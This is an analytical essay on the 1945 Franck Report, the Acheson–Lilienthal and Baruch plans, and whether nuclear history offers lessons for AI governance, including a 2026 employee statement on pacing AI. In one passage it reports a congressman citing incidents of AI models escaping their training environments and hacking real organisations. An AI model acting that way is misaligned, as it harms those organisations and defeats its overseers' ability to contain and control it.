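The Franck Report was right that the Soviet Union would find enough uranium, but the supply was precarious at first. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway says that in August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where its uranium would come from. A Soviet mission had found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, which by one account saved a year on the first reactor. In 1946 prospectors found large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany, and the early supply came mostly from Eastern Europe. Groves had claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled about 90 per cent of the world's uranium and thorium. The Franck committee had based its forecast mainly on the size of Soviet territory, but the additional land in the Soviet sphere of influence, which it mentioned in brackets, turned out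 to be a better reason to expect the Soviet Union to find uranium.

The Franck Report's forecast about war has not come true. Its summary treated war as the likely result of an arms race, and the committee expected whoever struck first to have the advantage. The committee did not foresee weapons that could survive a first strike, above all missiles on submarines, which would let a country retaliate even after losing its cities and airfields. Its fear made more sense in the early 1950s, when bombers stood at known bases. Eight decades without nuclear war do not prove that deterrence is safe, since luck may have played a large part.

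### Rationing, accounting and denaturing

Franck and his colleagues offered their methods of control as preliminary suggestions for statesmen and lawyers to study. The simplest was to ration uranium ore. Agents of an international Control Board would live at the mines, and each country would receive too little ore to separate fissile material on a large scale. Countries could still make radioactive substances for science and industry, but they would have to give up nuclear power.

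Accounting would allow nuclear power but required more trust. Countries could produce as much as they liked, while the Control Board tracked every pound of uranium mined. The committee thought this would be difficult because a reactor could use the same pound of fissile material repeatedly to make more from thorium, so it suggested tracking thorium as well.

Even with perfect accounts, countries would still hold material they could quickly turn into bombs if they broke the agreement. To guard against this, the committee relayed a proposal for denaturing, which means diluting fissile material with other isotopes that spoil it for bombs but not for power. It estimated that a country would need two or three years to develop a way of purifying the material again.

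Vaynman (2005), in *Nuclear Time Capsule*, credits the report with identifying control of nuclear materials as the best way for governments to stop the spread of weapons. Later practice supports this judgement. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which began work in 1957, check countries' accounts of their fissile material much as the committee had suggested.

### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

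In January 1946 Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson, the undersecretary of state, to study international control. David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company, led the committee's consultants, who included Oppenheimer. They began by looking for a workable system of inspection. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously concluded that inspection alone would fail.

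The consultants' reasons were partly technical. Peaceful and military programmes used the same materials and plants at most stages, so an inspector would often have to judge what the operators intended. An agency that did no research of its own could not recognise a factory built on an unfamiliar principle. The human problems seemed worse. One plant for separating uranium by diffusion would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. The consultants doubted that able scientists would take such dreary work, and expected local people to resent foreigners who did.

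The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority control the world's uranium and thorium and run every dangerous plant. Governments and companies could run safe operations under licence. Any national separation plant would then break the rules, so nobody would have to prove what it was for. The Authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that no one country would hold them all if the system collapsed. This plan went well beyond the Franck committee's accounting scheme, which had left production under national control.

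Denaturing had a supporting part in the plan, allowing countries to run power reactors that the consultants would otherwise have considered dangerous. Some of the public thought denaturing was a complete solution, and in April 1946 the Department of State (1946) published a correction by twelve project scientists, among them Oppenheimer, Compton and Seaborg. They estimated that building a plant to reverse denaturing, and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs, would take one to three years. A country that already had such a plant would need only months. They also warned that some denatured material would still explode, though much less effectively. Ten months earlier, Seaborg had signed the Franck Report, which gave a more hopeful estimate.

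Zaidi and Dafoe state that denaturing is not technically possible. That is fair for plutonium, because the isotope that would dilute it makes a bomb harder to design but does not prevent one. The claim is too broad for uranium, because uranium-235 mixed with enough uranium-238 cannot be used in a practical bomb unless someone enriches it again.

### The Baruch Plan

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present an American plan. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his speech to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on June 14, Baruch kept the Authority but added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which no country could veto. He also said that the public had overestimated denaturing. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the system was working.

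Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain. At the end of December the commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further.

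The order of steps mattered because each side feared giving something up and getting nothing back. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of uranium, including Soviet uranium. The United States could then have withdrawn and kept its bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, objected that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, its uranium resources and the state of its research, and that the Americans were asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

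Zaidi and Dafoe judge the failure of international control "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have looked to the Soviet Union like a mortal threat. Many American officials wanted the bomb to offset the Soviet army in Europe, and Stalin opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. However, the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes documents from his papers showing that in November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection bodies. A Soviet scientific adviser had just warned that opposing all verification made the Soviet position look weak, so the approval may have been meant to strengthen the Soviet side in the public argument.

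Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. If so, the Franck Report was wrong to think that only mistrust stood in the way of an agreement. Stalin's mistrust was real, but neither leader wanted an agreement enough to give up the bomb. But this evidence comes from after Hiroshima, so it cannot show what Stalin would have accepted in June 1945.

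### Did Hiroshima start the arms race?

Soviet records strongly support the Franck Report's warning that the first display of the bomb would set off a race. In May 1945, after Germany's defeat, the leaders of the Soviet project asked for only about 400 more people for its main laboratory. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that the whole project then employed perhaps a thousand. On August 20, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree by the State Defense Committee (1945) that put a special committee in charge of building a bomb, finding uranium at home and abroad, and gathering more intelligence. By 1951 the programme involved more than 600,000 people.

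The Soviet bomb programme, however, began before Hiroshima. Soviet spies obtained a British report on the feasibility of a bomb in October 1941, and Stalin ordered a research project in September 1942. In June 1945, the month of the Franck Report, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet leaders thus knew that their allies were building the weapon without telling them, which was reason enough for distrust even before Hiroshima.

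The records contain much less evidence about whether a surprise attack did more harm than a demonstration would have. Holloway believes that Stalin's immediate fear was that the United States would use its monopoly to dictate the postwar settlement. A bomb exploded over a desert would have given the Americans much the same monopoly, and Soviet delegates would have watched it work, so a demonstration might well have set off the same crash programme. The committee's alternative advice, to keep the bomb hidden if control was impossible, looks somewhat better, because Hiroshima persuaded Stalin to spend on a huge scale after years of good intelligence had failed to.

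### The nuclear taboo

Another argument is that following the report would have made the world more dangerous. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, and political scientists call the inhibition against doing so the nuclear taboo. On this view, people came to abhor the bomb because they saw what it did to a city, and an explosion on an empty island would have taught them far less. The first use might then have come in a later war, when both sides had more and larger bombs. Compton's covering note had made a similar point about the need for a warning.

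The Franck Report's own example of poison gas gives this argument some support, since the revulsion against gas followed its wide use in the First World War. But deterrence explains much of the restraint between nuclear powers without any taboo, though it explains less well why they have not used the bomb against countries that lack it. Hiroshima also set a precedent for use. If the United States had demonstrated the bomb and then not used it, it might have established a rule against use with no exceptions.

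It is impossible to know whether following the Franck Report would have turned out better, because events happened only one way. Nobody offered Stalin an agreement before Hiroshima, so documents cannot show how he would have answered. Espionage and rivalry had already gone so far that demonstrating the bomb would probably not have averted the arms race by itself, though it might have slowed it. It is even harder to say whether the memory of Hiroshima has prevented a worse attack since, because that depends on how people would have felt about a weapon they had never seen used.

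## How is the report used in AI debates, and does the comparison hold?

Writers on AI rarely cite the Franck Report, though some repeat its ideas without naming it. In 2005 the Carnegie Endowment called the report "still largely overlooked". Many people who worry about AI have since turned to nuclear history, but they usually cite the Szilard petition, Oppenheimer or the Manhattan Project as a whole.

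### What AI writers cite instead

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Its account of the 1940s covers Szilard's attempts at secrecy, Bohr's appeals to Roosevelt and Churchill, the Acheson–Lilienthal report and the Baruch Plan, but not the Franck Report. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2022), has a chapter on the scientists' efforts to influence events that doesn't mention the Franck Report either.

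Among essays for general readers, Hansen's article in The Atlantic comes closest to citing the Franck Report, though it does not name it. Hansen recommends the Met Lab scientists as a model for AI developers and lists their aims, including a preview of the bomb for Japan and international institutions to govern nuclear technology. Posner, in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, begins with the 1939 letter to Roosevelt. A Common Dreams essay on AI quotes the Szilard petition. In Scientific American's *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI's Danger*, an American legislator uses Oppenheimer's fear of an arms race to argue for new AI laws.

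The Manhattan Project also appeals to people who want AI to advance faster. *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, by Martin and Halina, opens by citing several calls for a crash programme on the wartime model. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) cites a 2024 recommendation to Congress for such a programme and a 2025 speech in which the energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

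Confusing these episodes leads to mistakes. Ord states that James Byrnes kept the Szilard petition from Truman, and so does Belfield in *Are you really in a race?* (2022). In fact, Groves held the petition back, and Szilard had taken Byrnes an earlier document, his March memorandum. The petition was also mainly a moral appeal, so anyone who wants a precedent for the claim that first use of a technology can spoil the chance of an agreement needs the Franck Report.

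### A duty to warn

Hansen argues that people who introduce revolutionary technologies have a moral responsibility to help society deal with the dangers. He draws three lessons from the Met Lab: nobody can take back a discovery, society can still regulate its effects, and civilians should decide how through an open democratic process. He compares the Army's wartime secrecy with private ownership of research today, because both keep the public out of decisions.

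In November 1945, people who had built the first atomic bombs founded the organisation that became the Federation of American Scientists. It still holds that technically trained people have an ethical obligation regarding how their work is used. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) applies nuclear lessons to AI.

Franck and his colleagues spoke up because secrecy kept everyone else from raising the alarm. By contrast, people argue about AI risk in public, and outsiders can take part. The closest parallel in AI is what employees know about their companies' unreleased models.

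In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote in a post that both companies were "gambling with our lives". *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces the post, which had drawn 169 million views, and a reply from the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised that anyone could reach so definite a conclusion after six weeks in the job. Other AI researchers backed Coxon's warning and the Pentagon rejected it, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). Bremmer left out most of Coxon's three years in the field, but Coxon's resignation is better evidence that he is sincere than that he is right.

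### Control before a race sets in

Franck's committee wanted governments to seek an agreement before the world first saw the bomb, since afterwards each would hurry to build its own. Hatz describes similar proposals for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues, for example, revive the Acheson–Lilienthal idea of international control and accept that governments would have to give up a good deal of sovereignty. Zaidi and Dafoe found that between 1944 and 1951 leaders seriously considered plans that would normally have looked naive. If a new technology makes leaders open to such plans only briefly, people who want international control have good reason to prepare their plans in advance.

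Several groups of scientists called for international action in 2026. In July, Nobel laureates, other scientists and religious leaders met at the Vatican and issued the Rome Declaration. According to *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin, 2026), they warned that combining AI with nuclear weapons was eroding human control over existential decisions, and urged world leaders to halt both arms races. In October, 400 scientists asked for an international body to oversee the most powerful models, according to *Συναγερμός από 400 κορυφαίους επιστήμονες* (Amprazis, 2026).

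These appeals come after the AI race has begun, whereas the Franck Report came before the public start of the nuclear one. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, doubt that rivals will agree early in any case. They argue that the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They expect no comparable agreement on AI until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like. This forecast of when governments will agree gives no reason to prefer waiting, and the superpowers went through the Cuban missile crisis before reaching their own balance.

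### Why expert warnings fail

In *The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb*, Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis draw a harsher lesson from Szilard's and Bohr's attempts to influence atomic policy. They conclude that prestige, expertise, sound arguments and access to leaders are not enough, and that only the person who makes a decision can reliably affect it. Bohr's case supports them well. Roosevelt told Bohr he agreed about approaching the Soviet Union, but the next month he and Churchill agreed in writing to keep the bomb secret and put Bohr under surveillance.

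One reply is that the atomic scientists had unusually hard aims, because they wanted leaders to change course during a world war and to trust Stalin. Other efforts led by scientists did better. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed on safety rules for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. Atmospheric chemists helped bring about the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer. In Britain, the Warnock Report of 1984 shaped the law on embryo research. In these cases the experts' advice was closer to what officials already wanted.

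The history of the bomb also counts against the claim that only decision-makers matter. Ord tells how Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States in 1941 to ask why nobody had responded to a British report on the bomb. He found that the head of the American effort had filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Oliphant told Lawrence about the results, and the two men pressed the case for a much larger programme. The Americans then spent more than a hundred times as much in three years as they had in the previous three. Neither man had the power to order this spending. Scientists could evidently persuade a government to build a weapon it had reason to want, but had much less success persuading it to hold back.

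Katja Grace's 2015 study *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons* found, in Hatz's summary, that Szilard achieved at best limited or ambiguous success, though his campaign for secrecy probably contributed to later censorship and made physicists more aware of how others might use their work. Ord gives the example of Szilard persuading Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite would work in a reactor. German scientists, who had measured graphite wrongly, came to rely on heavy water, whose supply the Allies could sabotage. But Soviet physicists published accurate figures for graphite, and the Germans seem not to have noticed, so Fermi's silence may have made no difference.

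Ord concludes that the atomic scientists showed great foresight and had some notable successes, but did not obviously do good on balance. He also blames the officials. Roosevelt reserved policy for a small political committee, and Bush told the scientists not to discuss it. Ord calls this a large mistake and suggests that the government could have commissioned the scientists' advice without promising to follow it.

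### A race that may not be real

Belfield worries about scientists who persuade governments too well. Szilard and his colleagues pressed for an American bomb because they feared a German one. In June 1942 Germany decided against a full-scale effort, which its experts thought would take three or four years. Belfield thinks the American programme brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. His other main case is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American analysts expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. A 1961 estimate put the Soviet total at four, compared with about forty American missiles.

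Belfield thinks AI researchers could make the same mistake by backing a crash programme against a Chinese one that does not exist. He advises them to check that a rival is really racing, to be wary of secrecy, and to keep their power as experts, including the power to leave. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, resigned after learning in late 1944 that there was no German bomb programme to deter. Belfield says no other scientist did.

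Readers objected that Belfield was judging with hindsight and had picked cases that suited him. American officials had also underestimated a rival, expecting the Soviet bomb to take a decade. Belfield agreed that the scientists were arguably right to support the project given what they knew at first. He said he meant the stories as a caution and had not tried to show which error is more common. Accurate information can also speed up a race as well as stop one. Ord points out that German leaders would very likely have expanded their own programme if they had known in 1942 how much the Americans were doing.

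This lesson applies more to the decision to build the bomb than to the Franck Report. Germany had surrendered by June 1945, yet Franck's committee did not ask the government to stop the work. The committee wanted the United States to keep developing the weapon in secret if international control proved impossible.

### The 2026 appeal to slow AI

On July 28, 2026, employees of the companies that build the most capable AI models published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that resembles the Franck Report in several ways but mentions no nuclear precedent. The employees wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

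At launch, 1,134 people had signed, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They included Anthropic founders Dario Amodei (its chief executive), Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The count passed 1,200 the next day, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and 1,300 by August 4.

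Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes OpenAI backing the statement as a company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In Congress, Josh Gottheimer endorsed the request and called for mandatory rules in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition* (2026). A September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) urged the companies themselves to negotiate a pacing framework immediately and let third parties verify it, because AI was likely to move faster than governments.

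| | Franck Report, 1945 | *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors or signatories | Seven scientists at one government laboratory | More than 1,100 employees of competing companies |
| Secrecy | Secret until 1946, then published with cuts | Public from the start |
| Addressee | The Secretary of War | The US government |
| Request | No surprise attack on Japan, and a policy aimed at international control | Support for an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI |
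| Power to act alone | None over the use of the bomb | Some executives could delay their own companies' work |

Franck's committee opposed a particular attack that was weeks away, so officials had to accept or reject its advice. The 2026 signatories asked for the means to slow AI but did not say when to use them, so a government could grant the whole request without ever slowing AI. This probably made the statement easier to sign, since a person could support it without believing AI was already moving too fast.

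The two texts also give different reasons why agreement is hard. Franck's committee blamed mutual mistrust, while the AI employees blamed competition between companies and countries, and a lack of tools. By the employees' account, rivals who do not trust each other could still reach an agreement if each could check what the others were doing. Franck's committee came close to this view, and it also sketched methods of control, which the 2026 statement lacks.

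The greatest difference is in the power to act, since Amodei runs one of the companies in the race, while Franck could only deliver his report and hope that someone read it. The signatories answer that a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to its rivals. Axios compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by competing although all would do better by holding back. That is a fair reason to involve the government, but the companies can still start to work out terms themselves. One signatory, John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he would like them to do so before the government becomes involved.

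### Companies, calculations and chips

Even a few physicists found it hard to coordinate restraint. In March 1939 Szilard, Teller and Fermi met to decide whether to publish work on the chain reaction. Fermi wanted to publish but accepted the majority's decision to keep quiet. A team in Paris published anyway, which ended the secrecy. Ord uses the meeting to illustrate the "unilateralist's curse", in which the most optimistic party decides for everyone because any one party can act alone. By 1945 one government controlled the American bomb, and one president could have called off the attack. AI is more like the 1939 case, because several companies in more than one country would have to hold back.

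Physicists could also calculate how powerful a bomb would be. In 1941 British scientists predicted that 10 kilograms of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 3,600 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb used five or six times as much uranium and released about four times the energy, so the estimate was good enough for planning. No similar calculation gives the chance of losing control of an AI system, and experts disagree about how to treat the uncertainty. Ord notes that AI developers think it conservative to assume slow progress, while safety researchers think it conservative to assume fast progress. Fermi and Szilard disagreed in the same way about the chain reaction.

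This difference matters less than it might seem. Nuclear calculations could go badly wrong, as in 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb exploded with three times the predicted force. And physics could not settle the Franck Report's central claim, which was about how the Soviet government would react to a surprise attack. AI risk is also no longer purely theoretical. Gottheimer cites incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic models escaped their training environments and hacked real organisations. These incidents show that containment can fail, but not that people would be unable to stop a more capable system.

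A general-purpose technology is harder to restrict than a weapon, because limits on it also deprive people of its benefits. Franck's committee faced this problem on a smaller scale, since its simplest plan for rationing uranium would have meant giving up nuclear power. AI has many more uses, and companies and governments want it for most of them. According to Hatz, this is why scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, though competition in military AI may be one.

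Several researchers hope to control AI through the advanced chips that developers need, much as Franck's committee hoped to control the bomb through uranium. Chips are physical objects, and a few firms dominate their supply. Hatz reports Baker's view that verification could become about as manageable as in nuclear arms control if inspectors focus on chips and governments prepare the methods early. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. Another weakness, according to Sastry and colleagues, is that developers can release a trained model for others to copy. Someone who copies a finished model avoids the most demanding part of the work, whereas a country that obtained a bomb design in 1945 still had to find the uranium.

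Critics of AI warnings also question the financial motives behind them. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, says the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story. Franck and his colleagues had no product to sell, whereas rules for pacing AI could protect the leading companies from new competitors. OpenAI's part in the wording gives critics reason to examine what it would gain. This suspicion applies more to executives than to employees who resign, and people with a financial interest can still be right about a danger. The possible conflict of interest is a good reason to let outsiders check the companies' claims and design the rules.

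### Gibbons's critique and a reply

Gibbons thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She examines what they imply about command, safety and the Manhattan Project as a model. She accepts part of the comparison on command, because in both cases one person has too much responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent, and the head of an AI company can make a similarly consequential decision to release a model. But a nuclear order kills directly, while a released model does damage later, when people use it for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. She cites two experts who argue that nothing in the nuclear world resembles the public release of a powerful tool that anyone can use and improve. She recommends giving the government more time to prepare, which is close to what the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* wanted.

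Hatz gives the best reply, arguing that a comparison can be useful even when the two cases differ. Nuclear history supplies concepts such as deterrence, examples of what to avoid, and precedents that make ambitious plans respectable. A nuclear policy that would fail for AI can still teach something if people understand why it would fail. This is a good reason to study the Franck Report for its ideas, such as judging the first use of a technology by its effect on later agreements. It is a weaker reason to use 1945 to predict what governments or companies will do now, because a prediction depends on how alike the cases are. Hatz's standard is also generous, because hardly any comparison could fail if both similarities and differences count in its favour.
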